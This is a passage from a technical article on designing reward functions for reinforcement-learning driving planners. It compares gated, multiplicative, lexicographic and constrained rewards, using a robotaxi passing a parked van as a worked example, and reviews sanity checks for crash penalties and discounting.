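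Gates divide outcomes into two classes, scores of zero and scores above zero, but do little to rank outcomes within each. Above zero, the weighted average trades progress against time to collision like any other weighted sum. At zero, a scrape, a fatal crash and a drive off the road all score the same. A partly closed gate also doesn't guarantee that its requirement takes priority, because a drive with one gate at 0.5 and perfect scores elsewhere gets 0.5, which beats a drive with open gates and an average of 0.4.

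If a gate sets a quantity to zero when the taxi breaks a rule, that quantity must never be negative. Otherwise, when the taxi is losing 0.1 points a second while it waits, closing the gate raises its reward from −0.1 to 0, which gives the taxi an incentive to break the rule.

Some planners use the PDM score to choose between plans while driving. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 candidate trajectories, predicts the components of the score for each and carries out the one with the highest total. Because crossing and squeezing past score the same here, small prediction errors would decide between them. During training, *CLOVER* also keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on all components, which preserves different balances of safety and progress. It limits how hard training pushes the trajectory generator towards the highest predicted score, since the generator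 could exploit the predictor's mistakes.

### CaRL: one reward, reduced by violations

Jaeger and colleagues apply the idea of gates at every step. Their planner, CaRL, earns reward only for completing its route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in step $t$. Each $p_{t,i}$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a final deduction that applies only when the episode ends. In the version for the CARLA simulator, the factors are:

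| Violation | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit |
| Projected collision within 1 second | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable driving | 1 down to 0.5, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds |

The last two stay in effect for 500 steps, or 50 seconds of training time. The comfort factor can't reach zero because an untrained policy always drives roughly, and a factor of zero would leave it with no reward to learn from.

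The episode ends when the car commits a serious violation: colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or moving no faster than 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. The car then loses any further reward it could have earned. $T$ is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for everything else.

Suppose, for illustration, that the van stands halfway along a one-kilometre route. To squeeze past, the taxi drives 0.8 metres off the centre of a 3.5-metre lane for 20 metres. Without discounting, and with perfect driving elsewhere, the returns are:

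| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Wait, and the van leaves within 90 seconds | 100 |
| Squeeze past | 99.1 |
| Cross | 98 |
| Wait, and the van stays | 50 |
| Drive into the van | 49 |

Crashing no longer scores higher than waiting, because waiting loses no reward until the episode ends, and then only the reward for the rest of the route. But squeezing past scores higher than crossing, because the reward has no factor for clearance. A designer who wants the taxi's order would have to add a clearance factor.

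The discount factor affects whether the taxi waits or crosses. CaRL does not explicitly penalise delay and relies on a discount factor of 0.99 at ten steps a second to create urgency. Crossing earns no reward during the five seconds that the taxi spends over the line, so it is worth about as much as standing still for five seconds and then driving on. The taxi would therefore cross if it expected the van to stay for more than five seconds. This limit is a side effect of setting the oncoming-lane factor to 0.

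Ending the episode after a collision has a similar side effect: the planner has less reason to avoid a crash as it nears its destination. A collision halfway along the route forfeits 50 points and adds a 1-point penalty, while one with 20 metres to go forfeits only 2 points and adds the same penalty. The team met this problem on nuPlan, where scenes run for the full 15 seconds even if the car has already finished its route. Planners trained there drove aggressively to make early progress and took less care to avoid collisions. To counter this, the team added a bonus for every step survived, which makes up 60 of the 100 points available.

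### The comparison with Roach

Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with the one used by Roach, an earlier CARLA planner. Roach's reward adds terms that compare the car's speed, position and orientation with targets computed by hand-written rules. These terms make learning easier by giving much more guidance at every step, but they also reward the planner for repeating the rules' mistakes.

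The experiment varied the *mini-batch size*, the number of recorded steps that the training algorithm averages over for each update. Large mini-batches are attractive because many computers can collect the data in parallel. Results are driving scores from 0 to 100, which multiply the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. They come from 36 routes with dangerous encounters and are averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

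| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (summed) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (multiplied) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the smaller size, the extra guidance helped and the Roach reward scored 13 points higher, but at the larger size, the policies trained on it mostly stood still. A stationary car in the middle of its lane earns good position and orientation rewards and loses only some of the speed reward. To do better, a policy must learn to accelerate and steer together, and these policies had only begun to accelerate by the end of training. The paper suggests that averaging over more steps removes the randomness that might otherwise have moved the policy away from standing still.

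That explanation is plausible but unproven. The larger mini-batch came from collecting four times as much data before each round of updates. Because the total amount of data was fixed, there were only a quarter as many updates, and training may have ended before the Roach policies finished learning. CaRL also had fewer updates and still improved, so its advantage at 1,024 is real. The best results of the two rewards, 38 and 34, are too close to tell apart given the variation between runs.

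The Roach reward differs from CaRL's in its rule-based targets as well as in its sum, so the experiment doesn't show that multiplying is better than adding in general. On nuPlan, the same team got its best results by adding terms for time to collision, speed and comfort in the benchmark's own ratios. The score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 with replayed traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 with reactive traffic, though this version also trained on twice as much data. The researchers advise against using this sum in general because it did worse in early CARLA tests. A parked car can collect 11 of the sum's 16 weight units (69%), but in nuPlan the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it can't begin by learning to stay parked.

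The Roach reward also had a loophole at traffic lights. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights have long red phases and short green ones. Early in training, some policies learned to wait through the green phase and earn the reward for the next red one, with no risk of a collision. Many later stopped doing this, but a fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed to increase its chance of getting a red light.

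A reward for correct behaviour at every step pays more the longer the drive lasts. CaRL closes this loophole by making the total finite: there are 100 points of route to collect, and waiting adds none. (Potential-based shaping, which belongs with training, is another way to give guidance without creating such an income.)

The larger mini-batches then made it practical to train on far more data. Trained on 300 million samples with mini-batches of 16,384, CaRL reached a driving score of 64 ± 2 over three runs, after a week on eight GPUs. A similar model trained on 10 million samples with mini-batches of 1,024 scored 31. Both the amount of data and the mini-batch size changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The original Roach method scored 22 on the same routes, but it used a thirtieth of the data and different training settings, so the reward accounts for only part of that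 gap. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it received advance information about each dangerous encounter, which no real car would have.

All these results assume perfect perception. CaRL receives an overhead image drawn from the simulator's records, which shows every vehicle, pedestrian, lane marking and traffic light accurately. The experiments therefore don't show whether the policy would keep its priorities if a camera missed a pedestrian beside the van or misjudged the speed of an oncoming car. The image also reaches only 78 metres ahead. An oncoming car at 70 km/h covers 97 metres while the taxi passes the van, so the lane could look empty when the taxi pulls out. A factor of zero for the oncoming lane can't train the policy to allow for a car outside the image.

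## Keeping requirements separate during learning

A single reward doesn't show which requirement an action would break. If the taxi's planner predicts a return of −3 for pulling out, the predicted problem could be a delay or a crash. Designers can instead give the learner several rewards or costs and have it keep a separate prediction for each. The learner then applies the priority order when it compares actions, so the designer no longer has to express that order as weights in a formula.

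### Filtering actions in order of priority

Lexicographic reinforcement learning looks for the policies that do best on the first reward, then for those among them that do best on the second, and so on. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives two families of algorithms for this.

The first family builds on Q-learning. A *Q-value* is the return that the planner can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The algorithm learns one Q-value per reward and chooses an action as follows:

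1. Start with all available actions.
2. Find the best Q-value for the most important reward, and drop every action that falls short of it by more than a small *slack* $\tau$.
3. Repeat with the next reward, using only the actions that are left.
4. After the last reward, choose at random from the remaining actions.

The planner sometimes skips these steps and tries a random action to keep exploring. It does this less often as training goes on.

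Here is the procedure at the van, with illustrative predictions written as penalties, so lower is better. Each reward has its own slack, which the general form of the algorithm allows.

| Option | Collisions per million passes | Missing clearance | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Squeeze past | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| *Slack* | *1* | *0.05* | *0.05* |

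All three options pass the first filter because they are within one collision per million of the best. The clearance filter then removes squeezing past and the blockage filter removes waiting, so the taxi crosses the line. With no slack, the choice would depend only on the first column, and the taxi would wait because of a difference of 0.4 in a million that may be entirely estimation error.

After each step, the algorithm updates every Q-value:

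$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s'$ is the next state, and $\Delta_i(s')$ is the set of actions that remain in $s'$ after filtering by the more important rewards. Without this restriction, lost time would be predicted as if the taxi might later squeeze past the van, which the clearance filter rules out.

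Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. The discount factors must be below 1, or every policy must eventually end the episode. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace while the planner keeps trying every action in every state. Finally, the slack must be above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the Q-values of any two actions. (Exact ties presumably don't count as gaps, since otherwise no slack would qualify.)

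A taxi's position and speed are continuous, so the first condition does not hold on the road. Nobody can check the last condition before training, because it depends on Q-values that are still unknown. With a larger slack, the guarantee is only that the final policy falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on each of the first two rewards. There is no guarantee from the third reward down, which leaves out three of the five levels in the taxi's order.

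A planner that controls the steering directly has infinitely many actions, so it can't list them and rule out the unacceptable ones. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the planner on one task at a time. Once the planner has learned to avoid collisions, the actions with Q-values within a threshold of the best make up that task's *action indifference space*. The next task can use only actions in this space, because all others get a Q-value of minus infinity.

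In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting a ∩-shaped obstacle. Of the methods compared, only this one kept collisions at zero while the agent learned the second task. Agents trained with some of the other methods cut through the obstacle to save time. A developer could also reuse a trained collision-avoidance task when the comfort rules change. However, the obstacle never moved, so a collision-free action was always available. The designer also has to choose the thresholds by hand.

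### Limits and self-adjusting weights

Another approach is to set a limit for each requirement. A *Markov decision process* is the formal name for the usual set-up of states, actions and rewards. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_j}(\pi) \le \kappa_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_{c_j}(\pi)$ is its expected total for cost $j$, and $\kappa_j$ is the limit on that cost. The usual way to solve the problem is to turn it into a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

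$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \sum_j \lambda_j\big(J_{c_j}(\pi) - \kappa_j\big), \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0$$

For fixed multipliers $\lambda_j$, maximising this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a weighted sum. The difference is that training sets the weights. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, use the standard update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \nu(\hat{C} - \kappa)\big)$$

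where $\hat{C}$ is the current estimate of the average cost and $\nu$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

Suppose every drive meets one van, and the limit is an average of 5 metres over the solid line per drive. Crossing takes 20 metres and saves 55 seconds, worth 0.1 points each, for a total of 5.5 points. At first the weight is 0 and the taxi always crosses, which is 15 metres over the limit. With $\nu = 0.01$, each update adds 0.15 to the weight. After two updates, each metre over the line subtracts 0.30 points, so crossing loses 6 points for the 5.5 it gains, and the taxi waits. The average is now 5 metres under the limit, so the weight drops by 0.05 to 0.25. The taxi then crosses again, because crossing loses only 5 points, and the next update raises the weight to 0.40. From then on the taxi crosses in one round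 out of four, which averages exactly 5 metres.

This example also shows that a limit on an average doesn't limit each drive. Each drive that crosses the line exceeds the 5 metres fourfold, but the other drives keep the average within the limit. Similarly, a limit of one collision per 10,000 drives permits 100 collisions in a million drives and doesn't restrict how severe each one may be. If the cost is discounted, later collisions also count for less.

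Some constrained methods instead limit the probability that a drive's cost exceeds a set value. This limits the share of bad drives but guarantees nothing about any particular drive. Ruling out a dangerous action on every drive requires checking each action itself, for example with a safety filter.

### Multipliers in order of priority

The second family of algorithms from Skalse and colleagues uses multipliers to enforce a priority order. It adjusts the parameters of a policy network directly:

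1. Improve the policy on the first reward until the return settles, and record that level, $k_1$.
2. Improve it on the second reward, on condition that the first return stays above $k_1 - \tau$.
3. Continue down the list, adding one condition for each reward already dealt with.

Doing this one reward at a time would be slow, so the algorithm works on all of them at once with different step sizes. The first reward has the largest step size, and the ratio between each step size and the one above it shrinks towards zero. By the time a lower reward has much influence, the higher ones have practically settled. Each update then amounts to a weighted sum in which reward $i$ has the weight

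$$c_i = \beta_i + \lambda_i \sum_{j>i} \beta_j$$

where $\beta_i$ is its step size and $\lambda_i$ its multiplier. With illustrative step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and all multipliers at zero, the weights are the step sizes themselves. If the first return drops below its recorded level and its multiplier climbs to 50, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.65.

Under the convergence theorem, the ordered version of an algorithm keeps whatever guarantee the original has with a single reward. If the original finds a local optimum, the ordered version finds a local lexicographic optimum. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a smooth policy, and a slack that shrinks to zero faster than the smallest step size. PPO has a near-global result, but it becomes exact only for infinitely wide two-layer networks.

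In the one driving test, a car had to get through a junction in dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. Every algorithm, lexicographic or constrained, collided about as often as a car that acted at random, yet all of them learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the learner moves on to the second objective when the first is too hard. This is a bad way for a robotaxi to fail, because a planner that can't learn to avoid crashes should not learn to get through junctions more often.

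### Preordered objectives at CARLA junctions

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough driving test, at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. Its priority order has five levels: safety (collisions and leaving the road), risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The network has one output branch per level, and each branch predicts quantiles of the return distribution. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the return that one drive in ten falls below.

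To compare actions on one level, the method first rescales the predictions by their spread. It then builds an ideal profile from the best value any action reaches at each quantile, and scores each action by its average distance from that profile. Two actions tie if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance. Otherwise the method eliminates the worse action, and no lower level can reverse this. The levels may be only partially ordered, as in a rulebook.

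By the paper's own formula, the score compares only average returns, although the paper presents it as a comparison of whole distributions. No action can exceed the ideal profile at any quantile, so an action's average distance from the profile is the profile's mean minus the action's mean. Subtracting one action's score from another's cancels the profile and leaves only the difference between their average returns. A manoeuvre that usually goes well but occasionally ends in disaster therefore ties with a consistently mediocre one if their averages match.

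The main baseline is IQN, a distributional learner trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards. The others are an ensemble of IQN branches and a network with one branch per objective that chooses the action with the best mean across them. The team trained each policy three times and tested it at three junctions it had not seen, with traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum:

| Policy | Collisions (%) | Reached the goal (%) |
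|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (IQN) | 25 / 47 / 54 | 74 / 51 / 43 |
| Ensemble | 27 / 45 / 49 | 70 / 53 / 50 |
| Mean across branches | 40 / 62 / 60 | 59 / 37 / 39 |
| Ordered, tolerance 0.4 | 22 / 40 / 51 | 76 / 58 / 46 |
| Ordered, tolerance 0.2 | 18 / 31 / 35 | 82 / 68 / 64 |
| Ordered only when driving, tolerance 0.2 | 14 / 28 / 34 | 82 / 65 / 61 |

The order clearly helps, and much of the gain comes from the tighter tolerance. At full density, the version with the looser tolerance barely differs from the weighted sum. A partial order that left risk and lane keeping unranked did about as well as the full order, as long as it was also used in training. This is useful for designers who don't want to invent a ranking just because the algorithm requires one.

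Abouelazm and colleagues prefer the version that also uses the order during training, because it reaches the goal more often in heavier traffic. But it collides more often than the version in the last row at every traffic density. The last-row version still has slightly fewer safety failures when drives off the road are counted along with collisions, so it would rank higher under the paper's own priority order, though the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. About 3% to 5% of the last-row version's drives ended without an arrival, a collision or a departure from the road, presumably because the car got stuck.

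In a similar test, the group's 2025 policy, trained on a single summed reward with a risk term, had collision rates within four percentage points of the preferred version's. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the similar results suggest that a single reward can do better than the IQN baseline did. The ordered planner also collided in a sixth to a third of drives, so it is far from ready for public roads.

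### LexiSafe and the reversed order

*Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded drives and no further trial and error. LexiSafe, by Yang and colleagues, combines it with a priority order. It estimates from the records how much each action raised or lowered each cost compared with what was usual in that situation. In the first phase, the policy imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a low crash cost. Later phases do the same for the next cost and finally for the reward, where multipliers penalise the costs so that training doesn't undo what the policy learned earlier. All phases adjust the same network.

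The driving test used recorded drives from the simulator MetaDrive, with two costs, crashes and speeding. One version put crashes first and the other put speeding first. The baseline was a weighted sum with a speeding weight of 1 and crash weights from 10 to 5,000. With crashes first, the crash cost fell while the speeding cost stayed fairly high. Then the speeding cost fell too, and finally the reward rose while both costs stayed within their limits. With the order reversed, the speeding cost came down first. No weight in the baseline reliably met the limits. (The paper shows these results as curves over several random seeds and gives no table for them.)

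This shows that the training phases follow the chosen order, but not what the car does when it can't satisfy both requirements, since both versions ended up within both limits. A better test would check whether the two versions act differently in scenes where the car can avoid a crash only by speeding. The baseline also had fixed weights, while LexiSafe adjusts its multipliers automatically, so the ordering may not have caused the difference. A comparison with a constrained learner that had the same multipliers but no phases would have settled this.

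LexiSafe's order is also weaker than a strict one, because any cost below its limit counts as safe. On five simulated-robot tasks, LexiSafe earned an average reward of 0.79 at 65% of the permitted cost, while another method, LSPC-O, earned 0.77 at 15%. A strict order would rank LSPC-O higher for its lower cost, but LexiSafe's order ranks LexiSafe higher for its reward, because both costs are below the limit.

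The theory behind the method assumes that the records cover whatever the learned policy might do. For the robotaxi, that would include pulling out around vans with fast traffic approaching. The bound on the amount of data needed grows with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 multiplies it by 16. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose and that the coverage is hard to verify.

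### How slack brings the trade-off back

A strict order that puts expected collisions first can still rank a taxi that never moves above one that carries passengers. Suppose a parked taxi has no chance of a collision and a moving one always has some, however small. The parked taxi then ranks higher, no matter how much the passenger loses. Forcing the taxi to finish its trips wouldn't help much, because the safest way to finish would then rank highest, and that might mean driving at walking pace.

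Abouelazm and colleagues say they use a tolerance because, with strict priorities, a negligible gain in clearance could outweigh substantial progress and keep the car stationary. One test by Skalse and colleagues may show the same effect. An agent had to cross a grid with unsafe squares, and on each step it had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. The lexicographic Q-learner was the safest of the algorithms, but it earned no reward.

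If the designer allows a slack $\tau$ of one extra collision per million at each decision, the taxi can set off. But the allowance applies again at each later decision, and over 100 decisions it may add up to one in 10,000. The bound $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ gives the same figure when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Skalse and colleagues prove that the underlying bound is tight, using an example in which a policy loses the full slack at every step.

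Over the 6,000 decisions of a 20-minute ride, the allowance could add up to 0.6%, or one collision in about 170 rides. This is a worst case, since most decisions won't use the whole allowance. To limit the added collision risk to one in a million for a whole ride, the allowance would have to be about 1.7 in ten billion per decision. No simulator run of realistic length can estimate collision risk that precisely, and if the allowance is smaller than the estimation error, noise determines the choice.

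The slack also makes the planner trade safety against other goals in an odd way. Extra risk below the threshold carries no penalty, so the taxi may accept 0.9 in a million to save one second. Above the threshold no benefit is large enough, so it would refuse 1.1 in a million even to let an ambulance through. A weighted sum at least penalises each unit of risk equally.

The tolerance in the CARLA study is a multiple of the standard deviation of the safety predictions rather than a fixed amount of risk. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a tolerance of 0.2 ignores differences of up to 0.02. If it is 0.001, the same tolerance ignores differences of only up to 0.0002. So the taxi tolerates larger differences in risk when its options differ widely in danger, which is when it should be most careful.

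Setting the slack for the whole drive, as the policy-gradient algorithm does, is better because the total allowance then doesn't grow with the number of decisions. But if a parked taxi has no collisions, the best achievable level is zero, so for the top requirement a slack of one in a million is the same as a CMDP limit of one in a million. Somebody still has to decide how much risk a ride may carry.

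### The axiomatic case for a strict order

There is a principled argument on the other side. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (a different paper with the same main title), start from the classical theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Four axioms together imply that an agent's preferences fit a single utility number, which the agent maximises on average:

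- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third gamble into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that, without the continuity axiom, an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in strict lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The resulting utility has two numbers. The probability of staying safe is compared first, and the expected reward given safety only breaks ties.

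They also prove that such problems have a fixed, non-random policy that is optimal from every starting state, if discount factors are below 1 and there are finitely many states and actions. In a CMDP, the best policy can depend on where drives start and may have to choose at random, like the taxi that crossed the line in one round out of four. A fixed, non-random policy is an advantage because a passenger or a court could reasonably ask why the taxi treated two identical situations differently.

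But the proof's conclusion applies only if its axioms hold, and Safety First doesn't describe what people want from a taxi. It would rank staying parked above a trip to hospital with a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, while people accept larger risks to buy milk. People's preferences about collisions seem to satisfy continuity, because some risk is small enough to be worth the trip. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that these may be less common in practice.

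Exact ties in collision risk are also rare in traffic, so the expected reward would hardly ever affect the choice between two manoeuvres. A strict order works better for requirements that the taxi can meet with certainty. Whether it stays behind a solid line in normal driving depends almost entirely on its own steering, so many ways of driving score exactly zero, and the next requirement can then determine the choice among them. Collision risk depends on other people and never quite reaches zero while the taxi is moving, so the designer has to give it an explicit limit or penalty weight.

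## Checking the reward before training

A designer can find many faults in a reward function with pen and paper, before any policy learns them. Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks for this. Six need only the reward function and a description of the task, and a designer can sensibly run them in this order:

| Check | What counts as a failure | Needs a trained policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | The designer has not stated the reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions | No |
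| Missing attributes | No term covers an outcome that matters | No |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No |
| Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that this does no harm | No |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from nearly everyone | No |
| Indifference point | The reward tolerates more crash risk than people do | No |
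| Learnable loopholes | A policy behaves badly in a way that the reward encourages | Yes |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until a trained policy looked good | Yes |

Incomplete specification, redundancy and trial-and-error design are only warnings. A failure on any of the other five means that the reward has a flaw.

Knox's group applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all from before the first version of the group's article in 2021, and examined ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward, discount factor, end conditions and step length. For the other nine, the group had to ask the researchers for the missing details. The eight research teams that explained how they had arrived at their rewards had all used trial and error.

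### Terms that are missing, doubled or misdirected

Knox's group judged that each of the ten rewards lacked at least one important attribute, such as passenger experience or obedience to the law, though they call this judgement highly subjective. Such gaps still occur. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) state that their reward has no penalty for running over stop lines.

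Redundancy is harder to spot. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers wear. The designer therefore has to separate out the overlap rather than delete either penalty. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) builds both checks into the design process. It turns a written task description into objectives and measurable outcomes, selects a small set of outcomes that still represents the objectives, and fits the weights to people's preferences. The resulting reward is a weighted sum and has the same weaknesses as any other weighted sum.

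To find shaping, a designer can ask whether anybody would care about a term if the drive had the same results without it. Nobody hires a taxi for its position in the lane. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly shaped the reward and two more arguably did, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the lane centre, overtaking or steering straight. Eight of the 13 were among the ten that the group examined in detail. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or gave any guarantee that it was harmless. (One known safe method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a score and rewards only the discounted change in that score.)

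The robotaxi's solid-line penalty is hard to classify as either shaping or true reward. Knox and colleagues count a penalty for overlapping the oncoming lane as shaping, but they also list obeying the law among the true attributes of driving. The solid-line penalty belongs in the true reward if it measures lawfulness. If the designer added it only to keep the taxi away from oncoming cars, it is shaping, and the collision term already serves that purpose.

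*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car would receive this bonus at every step of the episode.

### Comparing two drives

The next check is whether the reward ranks two trajectories the way almost everyone would. Knox's group compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

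The reward published with the CARLA simulator can score a crash higher than staying parked. According to the paper's appendix, the car gains 1 point per metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for the maximum collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 500 points, while a parked car scores none.

### The indifference point

Even a reward that ranks parking above a certain crash may accept far too high a risk of one. The *indifference point* is the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If $p$ is the probability of a successful trip, then at that point

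$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

Each crash also ends a trip halfway, so the distance per crash is this number plus one half, multiplied by the length of a trip.

Suppose a successful 10 km trip is worth 1, staying parked 0 and a crash halfway through a trip −10. Driving and staying parked then score equally at ten successful trips per crash, so the indifference point is one crash every $(10 + 0.5) \times 10 = 105$ km. A taxi that crashes every 110 km scores higher than one that stays at the depot. To require at least 500,000 km between crashes, or about 50,000 successful trips, the designer has to set the crash reward to about −50,000.

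None of the nine rewards required a lower crash rate than the group's estimate for a drunk 16–17-year-old driver in the United States, which is 37 times the crash rate of drivers that age. The strictest reward deducts $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ points for a collision, or 196,500 at 14 m/s, yet a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager was still acceptable under it.

The 500,000 km target in the example is illustrative. A real target must define a crash the same way the reward's collision term does. Knox's group used police-reported collisions, which leave out many scrapes. If the collision term covers every contact, a target based on police reports is too strict for scrapes and too lenient for deaths.

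They also suggest expressing the whole reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If a 10 km ride is worth $20 to everyone involved (an illustrative figure), one death cancels out the value of 580,000 rides. Using a dollar value gives the designer a separate penalty for a death and makes the assumption behind it easy to challenge.

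### Rewards published since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey on newer rewards, but the table gives the same calculation for CaRL, the reward of Sisask's team, and the rewards in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) and *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). All returns are undiscounted, and a parked car gets 0 under each reward.

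| Reward | Crash halfway | Full trip | Successful trips per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, CARLA version | 49 | 100 | None: the crash beats parking |
| Sisask et al., heaviest penalty | 2.6 | 10 | None: the crash beats parking |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | −0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* | −10 | 25 | 0.4 |

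The second row assumes a trip of 40 waypoints at 0.25 points each and a crash at 14 m/s, and leaves out a small lane-centre term. The third row assumes the trip ends at the crash. In the paper, the car may continue after a collision, and if it then reaches its goal it gets 0.25, which is also better than parking. The last row covers a collision with another vehicle and counts only the rewards at the end of an episode. Adding the paper's speed and progress rewards would favour driving even more.

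The four rewards are no stricter than the older ones by this test, but they can still be useful for research. Sisask's team varies the penalties to fill the simulation with different kinds of driver. CaRL's reward also discourages crashes, because a policy that crashes forfeits the rest of the route.

The operator decides whether a robotaxi leaves the depot, but the taxi itself makes the same kind of choice whenever it can stop safely, as it can behind the van. The check is most useful in those situations, with waiting in place of parking.

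### Why a correct penalty can stop learning

A crash value of −50,000 may reflect the right priority and still produce a taxi that never moves. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and even after improving to one crash per 100 successful trips, it averages about −494 points a trip, whereas parking gives 0. Training therefore favours parking, which is the correct choice for a policy this unsafe. But once the policy stays parked, it no longer gets the driving experience that would make it safer.

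Rare crashes also make the average return hard to measure. Near the indifference point, a policy crashes about once in 50,000 trips, and the returns have a standard deviation of about 224 points. Measuring the average return to within 0.1 points (one standard error) therefore takes about five million trips. Most batches of training data would contain no crashes, and a few would contain a single very large penalty.

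Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the crash penalty as the policy improves. The true reward keeps its final crash value throughout, and the lower initial penalty counts as temporary shaping. In the example, driving earns more reward than parking only while the penalty is smaller than the number of successful trips per crash. A policy that completes ten trips per crash can learn under a penalty of 5, and one that completes 1,000 can learn under a penalty of 500. If the penalty rises faster than the policy improves, the car goes back to parking.

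They propose this but did not test it. It deals with the early paralysis, but once the penalty reaches its final value, crashes are still so rare that the planner has few to learn from.

### What discounting does to the balance

Knox's group calculated returns without a discount, although nearly all the papers they examined used one in training. A designer should therefore repeat the calculation with the discount that the algorithm will use. With a discount of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a crash ten seconds ahead counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of an immediate one. A crash 30 seconds ahead counts for about 5%.

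The step length matters as much as the discount factor. One paper in the survey used a factor of 0.99 with 0.4-second steps, so a crash ten seconds ahead kept 78% of its weight.

Discounting can make a reward either more or less cautious, because it also shrinks the benefits of driving. Take a 20-second drive that is worth 1 point in total, with a possible 10-point crash penalty after ten seconds. The number of successful drives per crash at indifference depends on when the car earns the point:

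| When the car earns the point | No discount | 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 10 | 27 |
| Evenly along the way | 9.5 | 7.7 |

Discounting makes the reward function stricter if the reward comes at the end, because that reward loses more value than the penalty for an earlier crash. It makes the function more lenient if the car earns progress rewards steadily, because the car collects some of them at almost full value while the crash is still far off. Most designs reward progress at every step, so a designer who calibrates the penalty without a discount will usually end up with a less cautious taxi than intended.

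### Model checking a reward automaton

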